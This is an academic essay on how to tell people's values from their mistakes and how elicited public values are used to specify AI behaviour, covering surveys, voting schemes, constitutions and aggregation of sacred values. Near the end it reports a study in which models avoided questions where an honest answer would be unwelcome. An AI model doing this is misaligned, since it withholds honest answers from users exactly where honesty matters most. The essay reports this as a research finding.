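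A gap between what people say and what they do undermines a prediction more than a moral judgement. If the landowner predicted that she would refuse to sell and then sold, her prediction was wrong, and researchers should not use it as a measure of what she would do. If she judged that selling was wrong and then sold, the judgement may still be an accurate report of her moral view, just as a thief can sincerely believe that theft is wrong. The evidence in her behaviour about whether she holds the commitment comes mainly from how she sold and what she did afterwards, such as whether she sold only under pressure, hid the sale, or tried to buy the land back once she could afford it.

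## Separating values from mistakes in what people say and do

If an owner sells her forest and later tries to buy it back, most people would say that selling it was a mistake. They assume that trying to buy it back shows what she values and that selling it doesn't. Someone could just as well assume that she sold because she cared more about the money, and that trying to buy the forest back was a sentimental lapse.

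The same problem arises in a simpler case. A woman with a good salary says, whenever anyone asks, that giving to the poor matters greatly to her. She gives nothing. At least three explanations fit everything she says and does:

| What she values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Helping the poor | Badly: she means to give but puts it off every month |
| Keeping her money and being well thought of | Well: praising generosity costs her nothing and pleases people |
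| Neither | Not at all: she repeats what people around her say and never thinks about her bank payments |

Her failure to give is a mistake only under the first explanation. Under the second, she gets what she wants, and under the third, neither her words nor her spending expresses a value. Sen's point that a choice doesn't show its motive also applies to what she says.

### Many values fit the same behaviour

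Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They were interested in AI systems that would learn what people want by observing them. They divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. A value function (they call it a reward function) gives each act in each situation a number for how much the person values it. A planner turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness:

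planner(values) = behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who wants to work out a person's values from her behaviour. They generously assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

Their first result is that the woman's behaviour alone rules out no value function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever values it started from. This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if you have no idea which value function is right, then whatever you do, there is one by which you lose at least half of the most you could possibly lose.

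The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and value function together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour can generate it, by applying the planner to the values. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for her behaviour with a few extra lines.
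2. A few more lines turn the program for her behaviour into an absurd pair that also fits. For example, she gives a value of 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else, and always picks the act with the highest value.
3. The absurd pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.

Two other absurd pairs are about equally short. In one, she values nothing, and the planner produces her behaviour anyway. In the other, she hates everything she does and always picks the act she values least.

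We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of values from its opposite. If you reverse the sign of every number in the value function and have the planner reverse them back, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. So if the woman could be someone who wants to help the poor but procrastinates, she could also be someone who wants to harm the poor but is so bad at it that she acts in exactly the same way.

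The proof that any values fit any behaviour needs no special conditions, but the proofs about simplicity hold only for programming languages in which the extra lines are few. Somebody could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, and no agreed definition of a reasonable language would exclude it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people in different cultures judge rationality differently, and that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of it for thousands of years without success. If this conjecture is false, the reasonable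 explanation is about as complex as the absurd ones, so simplicity still gives no grounds for choosing it.

I think we have a good reason to dismiss the procrastinating villain, which is that evolution could hardly produce someone who pursues all her aims backwards. But that reason comes from outside her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we need something beyond behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. The point about evolution also doesn't help us choose between the three explanations in the table, since each describes a kind of person most of us have met.

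Observing how a person reasons might help separate their values from their mistakes. In an example from the paper, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If we could read the steps of her reasoning, we could tell whether she was judging by the cards or by Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires further assumptions.

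### Why asking her does not settle it

Asking the woman in a survey whether she regards her failure to give as a mistake does not solve the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. The proof applies even to an observer who knows everything she would do, including how she would answer every survey. She may answer sincerely, to please the interviewer, or out of habit.

A person's answers become useful once we assume something about when people's words are informative. For example, we might assume that people report their values truthfully if they are anonymous and have nothing to gain by lying. If she then says on an anonymous form that giving matters to her, this counts against the explanation that she only wants to be well thought of. But she might still be repeating what others say, so we would also have to assume something about when an answer expresses her own view.

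Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, defend a modest version of this approach. They think that economists shouldn't take what people say at face value, but that a good model of someone's decisions should explain both her statements and her behaviour. For example, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had quit for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. The failed attempts make it hard to believe that all these smokers were just saying what doctors like to hear. Similarly, the woman's words would be more credible if she had set up a monthly donation and cancelled it when the car broke down.

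Armstrong and Mindermann object to relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, because those assessments also depend on circumstances. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. So anyone who relies on the woman's opinion of herself has to decide which of her opinions to use.

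### Modelling the mistakes

Researchers can specify in advance which kinds of mistakes people make, then infer their values and mistakes together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, something delayed by d days counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value.

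An example with invented numbers shows how this could explain why the woman never gives. Suppose a donation costs her 4 and, a day later, does good that she values at 6. If she has to pay today, the donation is worth −4 + 6/2 = −1 to her, so she keeps the money. If she would pay in 30 days, it is worth −4/31 + 6/32, or about +0.06, so she sincerely plans to give. But when the day comes, the donation is worth −1 to her, and she keeps the money.

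Evans and colleagues tested their model on people walking to lunch in a small imaginary town. One walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. One explanation the model allows is that the walker prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation would. In a third example, a walker eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 59% that he prefers the café, although counting his choices would suggest that he prefers doughnuts.

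Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought he preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as support for the model, but in a sample this small, 54% is too close to half to show that most people reason this way. Their other experiments support the model better. When 120 people knew that a walker had chosen the café before and wasn't misinformed, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Without this background, people favoured other explanations, such as that the walker had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

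The main objection is that the result depends largely on which mistakes the model includes. Researchers will infer that the woman cares about the poor if their model includes impatience but not the wish to impress, and that she doesn't if it includes only the wish to impress. Evans and colleagues also treat the value of a meal before discounting as what the walker really prefers. This is plausible for doughnuts, but they had to judge which of his conflicting preferences counts, because the data didn't show it. They checked the model against people's intuitions and say that researchers need a different standard. A model that matches people's intuitions will reproduce any mistakes people share about one another.

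### Deciding which choices to trust

Economists have also tried to identify the choices that are least likely to be mistakes. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not serve someone's true interests:

- She accepted a default without choosing.
- The options were complicated.
- She had little experience of such choices.
- Somebody was marketing one of the options.
- The costs and benefits came at different times.

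Defaults can have a very large effect. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. It seems unlikely that the form changed how much people valued their old age. When another firm required new employees to say yes or no within 30 days, the enrolment rate was between those produced by the two defaults. An employer could similarly ask the woman to say yes or no to a monthly donation from her pay, which would at least show whether she had just never got round to it.

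Beshears and colleagues also give more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. This is good evidence that paying the early fees was a mistake. Experience is a less helpful guide to what people value in charity, because a donor rarely finds out what her money did for a stranger, and someone who walks past beggars every day may stop noticing them.

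A deeper problem is that this approach is designed to find the choices that serve a person's own interests. If the woman would be happier keeping her money, her failure to give might count as a success. Keeping a promise to the dead might count as an error because it benefits nobody. Unless "interests" includes everything a person cares about, researchers can't use this approach to distinguish a non-welfare commitment from a mistake.

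In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid asking about true interests. According to Bernheim, inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both have serious conceptual problems. Bernheim and Rangel instead say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may affect her choice but that an adviser should ignore.

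If the woman pledges in January to give away part of her December bonus but decides in December to keep it, she hasn't unambiguously chosen either option over the other. If she wouldn't burn the money at either time, the criterion still ranks both giving and keeping it above burning it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that under weak assumptions such rankings never form a cycle. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

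This is an honest way to treat conflicting choices, but it doesn't settle the disputed cases. Some would favor the woman's January choice because she made it calmly, and others her December choice because she then felt what the money was worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this disagreement. They allow analysts to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but analysts must justify doing so. The criterion also treats a consistent failure to act on a value as a preference. If the woman kept her money every time she could have given it, the criterion would rank keeping above giving, whatever she had said in surveys.

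### What people endorse on reflection

Researchers could also look for the values a person endorses after thinking about them, even if she doesn't live by them. Baron and Leshner take this view in their work on sacred values. They point out that people may want public decisions to follow values they breach in their own lives, and that people who learn they have breached a value may regret the act rather than give up the value. The woman could vote for higher taxes to fund aid to the poor without contradicting herself, just as a smoker might support a ban on selling cigarettes.

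To apply this standard, a researcher could show the woman her bank statements for the past ten years next to her survey answers and ask which she would like to change. By her own standards, her spending was the mistake if she wishes she had given money to the poor, and her answers were the mistake if she decides she cares about the poor less than she thought. Unlike a standard based on her interests, this one allows for non-welfare commitments, because she may endorse a value that benefits no one.

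People can endorse things that seem to conflict. Baron and Leshner cite a 1983 American survey in which 89% of people supported free speech for everyone, whatever their views, but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis or the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. They note that these answers may not conflict, since someone can have free speech without a television slot. If the answers do conflict, they don't show whether people should tolerate the broadcast or qualify the principle. Baron and Leshner compare such principles to the claim that all apples are red, which people may accept until they think of a green one.

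The main objection to this standard is that the result depends on how the person reflects. The woman might regret her spending after talking to an aid worker and defend it after talking to her accountant. We could ask her to hear both, take her time and answer in private, and I think that answer would deserve more weight than one given to a stranger conducting a survey. But she might not accept those conditions, and if we asked her to reflect on them, her answer would again depend on how she did it.

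### Checking whether different methods agree

All these approaches rest on assumptions that someone could reject, so agreement among several of them would be reassuring. Beshears and colleagues suggest that governments should give advice only when different measures of people's interests tend to agree. But two measures can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are supposed to measure. Psychologists have a standard test for this, from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

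Here is an example with two values, helping the poor and keeping promises. In each of two studies, people rate their own values and their friends also report on them. All the numbers are invented:

| Correlation between | Value | Method | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping (own rating) and helping (friend) | Same | Different | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Promises (own rating) and promises (friend) | Same | Different | 0.50 | 0.20 |
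| Helping (own rating) and promises (own rating) | Different | Same | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Helping (friend) and promises (friend) | Different | Same | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Helping (own rating) and promises (friend) | Different | Different | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Promises (own rating) and helping (friend) | Different | Different | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first is that measurements of the same value by different methods should correlate. The second is that these correlations should be higher than those between different values measured by different methods. Both studies meet these two requirements. The third is that the same correlations should also be higher than those between different values measured by a single method. Study 1 meets this requirement because 0.50 and 0.55 are higher than 0.30 and 0.35. Study 2 fails it because its ratings mostly reflect who gives high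 ratings to everything, and its friends' reports mostly reflect who is well liked. The fourth requirement, that the values should be related to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, can be tested only with at least three values.

The first two rows of Study 2 show modest positive correlations, which alone might lead a researcher to conclude that the measures work. Campbell and Fiske found in 1959 that most published evidence was incomplete in this way, and that measures usually failed the third requirement when researchers had enough data to check it. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

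In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the original test doesn't formally test for statistical significance or correct for measurement error. They propose correcting for the error and then testing each requirement statistically. The schoolchildren's data still fail the test after a rough correction with Spearman's formula. The reliabilities were 0.80 for classmates' ratings of honesty, 0.82 for their ratings of courtesy and 0.38 for the word-association test of honesty. With the correction, the correlation between the two measures of honesty rises from 0.12 to about 0.22, while the correlation between rated honesty and rated courtesy rises from 0.74 to about 0.91.

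Marsh and colleagues also think researchers are often too quick to treat differences between methods as error. Borg and Bardi made a similar objection to centring.

Honesty is close to a moral value, but the children's study measured it as a personality trait. There may be studies that apply the full test to moral values, but this section is not based on a search for them. The comparisons of value ratings with behaviour described earlier mostly correspond to the first two rows of the table. For instance, the correlation between concern for the environment and recycling is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly ratings of concern for the environment correlate with ratings of concern for tradition on the same questionnaire.

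This test separates values from the peculiarities of each method, but not from mistakes that all the methods share, so a measure that passes it can still be wrong about what people value. The woman's friends may report that she cares about the poor because she has told them so for years, and their reports would then match her ratings even if she had never cared. Researchers can make this less likely by combining methods with different weaknesses, such as anonymous ratings, yes-or-no decisions about donating from her pay, and her reaction to her own bank statements. Correlations between these methods still can't confirm that they don't all go wrong in the same way, so researchers have to assume it.

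## Using elicited values to specify what an AI system should do

AI developers have to make assumptions like these because their systems will act on some set of values, whether or not anybody has measured people's values well. Value specification means deciding which values an AI system should act on and writing them down or training them in. Researchers have tried basing it on public input by asking people to choose between cases, vote on general principles, describe what they pay attention to, or rank a model's answers.

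### Averaging a million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from the Moral Machine to build a system that could choose for a self-driving car. It works in four steps:

1. Players choose between pairs of accidents. The data covered 1,303,778 people, who made about 14 choices each.
2. A program estimates each player's weights for 23 features, such as the number of elderly men at risk and whether the victims are crossing legally.
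3. The program averages the weights of all the players.
4. When a car faces several options, it scores each one with the average weights and picks the highest.

The weights come from a model closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in this model all the common voting rules would accept the option with the highest average score. So it hardly matters which voting rule the car uses, but this is mostly because the third step has already merged the voters into one average voter. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the result to other definitions of a winning option, such as the one a majority prefers. It left open whether voters could manipulate the outcome by misreporting their preferences.

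Averaging the players' weights seems to change few decisions. A slower vote that kept the players separate picked the same option as the average weights in 98.2% of accidents with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. The average therefore represents the votes well, but that doesn't mean a car should follow them.

Noothigattu and colleagues expected averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless or badly informed players. Averaging does cancel out random errors, but it can't remove a distortion that affects most players in the same way. The Moral Machine made people choose between saving men and saving women, so the average favours women, although nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted cars to ignore sex. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that features such as sex are contentious, and they proposed the vote only for emergencies that neither engineering nor the law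 can resolve.

Some of the same researchers later used this approach to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a charity. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. I find this application more convincing than the one to self-driving cars, because the voters knew the problem and would be affected by the results.

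### Principles written by the public

Weights are hard to read or argue about, so other projects have asked people for principles in words. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) built on a training method from Anthropic in which a language model compares pairs of possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Developers then train a model to produce the answers that fit the constitution better.

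The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant. One of the statements the moderators removed was that the AI should report illegal activity. They removed it because the model had no means of doing so, a reason that would not apply to a system that can send email.

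To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose 80% of participants are in the first group. If 95% of that group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, 88% of all participants agree, but the consensus score is only 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the statement fails. If everyone in one group rejects a statement, its score is zero, whatever the other group thinks.

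The formula protects a large minority that votes together, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the formula does little for a small minority. If 20 people in a group of 400 reject a statement on principle, they lower the group's agreement by at most five percentage points.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who talked to both noticed little difference. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to political questions matched every political group's opinions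 slightly less closely, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This may be a success, since the public had asked for impartiality.

The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for particular principles. They also left the model to decide how to handle conflicts between principles. This is a serious gap because most hard cases about values are conflicts between things people endorse separately.

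### Interviews about what matters in a situation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that publicly drafted principles are often too vague to guide a model. Participants in the earlier project had supported statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for the same statement and mean different things by it.

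Their alternative starts from a particular request, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot for advice about an abortion. It has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in such a situation.
2. It writes the answer up as a "values card", leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. If you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, for example, whether it is open is only a means, but whether it allows an intimate conversation may reflect something you value.
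3. Participants compare cards and say which is wiser in that situation. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it captures what was important about the other or balances it against something else.

The result is a "moral graph", a network of values in which arrows point from each value to one that people consider wiser. In the abortion case, one card was about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was about helping her find people with more life experience. A model could retrieve the values participants thought wisest for a similar request.

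Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so they did not show that it would improve a model's advice.

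The approval rates are encouraging, but experiments on choice blindness show that people can defend a statement they never made, so they may also accept a card that a fluent chatbot has written. The interviews could also filter out non-welfare commitments. If someone offers "Abortion is murder" as a value, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to when choosing. Their answers may be more informative than the slogan. But some people believe abortion is wrong whoever chooses it, and a card about how to support a friend leaves out that judgement.

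### Comparing the public with a company's own rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In early 2025 OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests for which the best answer was debatable, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

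People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model each proposed changes to reduce the disagreement, and the company's reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others.

The 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI supplied the requests and generated the answers that people ranked. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than because the Model Spec reflects their views. Participants ranked the answers without weighing trade-offs between principles, such as sexual content against children's safety, and researchers did not ask them afterward whether the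 proposed changes expressed what they meant. The disagreements are more useful than the overall rate because OpenAI can use them to identify rules to reconsider. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in this kind of public input.

### Telling a system or showing it

All these projects try to find values for a system that many people will use. An AI agent that acts for one person also needs to learn what that person wants, either from instructions or from past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these two sources in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their experiment used choices between money lotteries, such as a guaranteed payment or a larger but riskier one, which had no moral content.

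The 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they chose between 13 new pairs themselves. The researchers measured how many of these later choices a language model predicted correctly:

| What the model had | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
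| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Most of the gap seems to arise because people find it hard to describe their own preferences. When one method was more accurate for them, only 56% of people picked it, which is not clearly better than chance.

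These results don't show that an AI system should learn morality from what people do. Both methods improved on having no information by less than ten percentage points, and they were tested on how well they predicted a person's own later choices. That test is reasonable for lotteries, but it works less well for a woman who says she values helping the poor but never gives. A system given only her bank statements would match her behavior perfectly by never donating. She might prefer a system that followed her instructions, even though it would predict her choices badly.

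When a person's instructions and choices conflict, a system also has to favour one of them. Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information and examined cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The same person might therefore get a generous agent from one company and a stingy one from another, without anyone having decided which of the person's values should count.

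### Three ways to write down a commitment

Suppose the forest's owner puts an AI system in charge of her estate and tells it that the trees matter for their own sake. Her commitment could enter the specification as a weight, a strict priority or a constraint. A weight lets enough money outweigh a tree, while a strict priority puts keeping the forest standing before everything else. A constraint forbids the system from felling any tree but doesn't require it to protect trees from other threats.

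| Decision | Weight | Strict priority | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell one tree for $20 million | Yes, unless the weight is enormous | No | No |
| Fell one diseased tree to save a hundred | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spend all the estate's income to cut the risk of fire from one in a million to one in two million | No, unless the weight is enormous | Yes | No |

A strict priority gives the worst results in practice, because almost every decision affects the forest a little and the system would never pursue any other aim. A constraint leaves more room for other aims, but someone has to define it. If it also forbids tiny risks to the trees, the system can't drive a truck past them. Two constraints can also conflict, for example if the law requires landowners to fell diseased trees. With a weight, the system can always reach a decision, but it might choose something she wanted to rule out.

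Some of the methods described above can't express these differences. Averaged weights can't represent a constraint. Huang and colleagues could have included one, but they rewrote each statement as a comparison, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which loses the meaning of any rule a participant intended as absolute. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a system first apply whatever ethical and legal principles people have specified, and use the vote only where those principles leave the decision open. This mixed design seems the most promising for non-welfare commitments, provided that people can agree on which ones to put first.

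### When one person's value is infinite

They may not agree. Imagine that ten villagers own the forest together and ask the system whether to build a road through it. Nine give the road a score of +10. The tenth holds the forest sacred and gives it minus infinity. The average is

(9 × 10 − ∞) / 10 = −∞

so the system rejects the road, and would do so even if nine million people wanted it. Now suppose that one of the nine believes that the road, which leads to a shrine, must be built at any cost. The average becomes

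(8 × 10 + ∞ − ∞) / 10

which has no value at all, so the system has no answer. Very large finite numbers don't help much. If the two enter −1,000,000 and +2,000,000, the average is +100,008, and the road wins only because its supporter wrote down a bigger number.

Fitting a model to people's choices can produce infinite weights even if no one intended them. In the Moral Machine data, each player made about 14 choices, and the model had 23 weights. With so few choices, some set of weights will often reproduce every answer a player gave. Doubling those weights always raises the probability the model gives those answers, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. The programmer must therefore limit the size of the weights, and that limit partly determines how much each player influences the result.

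There are several ways to get an answer for the villagers:

| Method | One villager holds the forest sacred | Another holds the road sacred |
|---|---|---|
| Limit scores to between −100 and +100 | No road (average −1) | Road (average +8) |
| Limit scores to between −50 and +50 | Road (average +4) | Road (average +8) |
| Majority vote | Road (9 to 1) | Road (9 to 1) |
| Let anyone veto an option | No road | Both options vetoed |
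| Count sacred objections first, then average the ordinary scores | No road | One objection each, so the other eight decide on the road |

Limiting the scores turns sacred values into merely strong ones, and in the first case whoever sets the limit decides whether to build the road. A majority vote ignores how strongly people care, so it would count the tenth villager's horror at the felling the same as a mild dislike of traffic.

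A veto respects every sacred value but soon rules out every option. If each of 1,000 people had an independent 1% chance of holding a sacred objection to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Objections may be far more common, since the students in Lim and Baron's study gave absolute answers more than half the time. A veto also rewards people for calling an ordinary preference sacred.

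Counting sacred objections first can settle the conflict over the shrine, but it lets one objector outweigh any number of ordinary interests. It also treats all sacred objections as equal, even if building the road would destroy one villager's religion and not building it would only slightly hinder another's.

Sometimes there is no need to aggregate people's values. If each villager owned a separate plot, each could use a system that followed their own values. Similarly, OpenAI invests in personalisation because no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. But this only works if one user's system doesn't affect other people, so it wouldn't work for the road, which would run through all ten plots.

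Before choosing a method, researchers should check that the values are really infinite. Many people who say "never" accept very small risks to the thing they hold sacred, and some give way when the alternative is to lose more of the same thing. Asking the tenth villager about such cases might reveal a road she would accept, such as one that goes round the oldest trees. If she still refuses, every method in the table either overrides her or lets her decide for everyone, unless an opposing sacred claim cancels hers. I don't think a community can use a formula to choose between those outcomes.

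### Whether models act on the values they state

Even if developers knew exactly what people value and specified it perfectly, a model might not act on those values. A model could also faithfully follow a specification that misrepresents the public. Several studies have compared the values that models endorse in their answers with the choices they make.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked commercial language models 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then described specific cases. In one, the model controls a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one, and in a variant it would hit two. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general question and the specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini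 2.0 Flash.

Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five can consistently refuse to sacrifice two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the model then had to play a man choosing between two women. The model's choice could not contradict its earlier answer, because the general question was about what people do.

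*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured agreement between a model's stated values and its decisions depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. The study compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because only its clearer rankings remained. When models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, many gave them so often that little was left to rank, and correlations fell to around zero or below.

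So a low correlation doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values. The model may have no firm ranking of those values, and a forced choice hides that, much as the Moral Machine hid the view that a victim's sex should not matter. Mahajan and colleagues also added each model's stated ranking to its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's decisions closer to the ranking, and it made the match worse for models in the Claude family. Developers therefore can't assume that giving a model a list of values will make it act on them.

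The dilemmas in both studies were only descriptions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticise Gu and colleagues on this point, and had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the ones they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, they would choose such a question over one without this feature an estimated one time in about seven.

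This is better evidence about conduct, because the models had to act on their choices. It doesn't show that they are dishonest, since declining to answer a question is different from lying. Wang and colleagues also did not ask the same models how much they value honesty, so the experiment can't measure a gap between what they say and what they do. But a specification that requires only honest answers would miss this pattern, because a model could give only honest answers and still avoid the questions where honesty mattered most.

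### Preferences or standards for a role

Much of this work assumes that people's preferences are the right target for an AI system, and there are good reasons to think so. Targeting preferences lets people, rather than developers, say what matters. Preferences can include non-welfare commitments, since someone can prefer that a promise to the dead be kept. Models of preferences are also comparatively easy to test, because researchers can check them against a person's next choice.

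Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against this assumption. Their case has three main parts:

- Preferences leave out the reasons behind them. If doctors find a way to make kidney transplants succeed in heavy drinkers, people who ranked drinkers lower because the kidney might fail should change their minds, but people who blamed drinkers for their illness need not. A record of the rankings can't tell a system who had which reason.
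- Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every amount of one against every amount of the other. A model that assigns each option a single number has to invent a ranking where the person has none.
- The theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't say which are acceptable. A consistent wish to humiliate one's neighbours would satisfy it.

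Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate. We already expect human professionals to follow such standards. A good estate manager follows the owner's instructions within the law, asks when they are unclear and doesn't cheat the neighbours for her benefit. He doesn't try to infer from her shopping habits whether she would like to sell the forest.

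Klingefjord and colleagues give another reason not to rely on what the user wants. A system that faithfully helps a campaign win votes might produce propaganda so persuasive that it damages public debate, and most people would oppose that.

Role standards still require elicitation, because somebody has to find out what the affected people would accept. Villagers who can't agree about the road may also disagree about what an estate manager should do. Standards work best where a role already exists and people broadly know what to expect from it. Within such a role, preferences are still the best evidence for many decisions, such as which of two acceptable paths the owner would like through her forest.

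### Which decisions the methods can support

Present methods are good enough for decisions that are personal, frequent and easy to reverse. A system that learns from a few choices how long its user likes answers to be will sometimes be wrong, but the user will notice and can correct it. Present methods also seem good enough to identify principles with very broad support, if the result holds when the question is reworded. Over 90% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted self-driving cars to ignore people's sex under both versions of their question, so a developer can reasonably rely on that preference in Britain and the United States.

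Surveys are also useful for finding faults in an existing specification. If most people in a varied sample dislike what a rule makes a model do, the developer has reason to reconsider the rule, even if the survey can't show what should replace it. Surveys can also help allocate scarce goods when respondents are well informed, answer many questions and can object to the results, as in the food project.

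The methods are not reliable enough to decide close cases with serious consequences. When two kidney patients are nearly equal by a person's own weights, her choice between them may change within a week. A hospital that broke such ties with a model trained on these choices would often be acting on how people happened to answer that day. A lottery might be fairer, and it would at least be clear how the patient was chosen.

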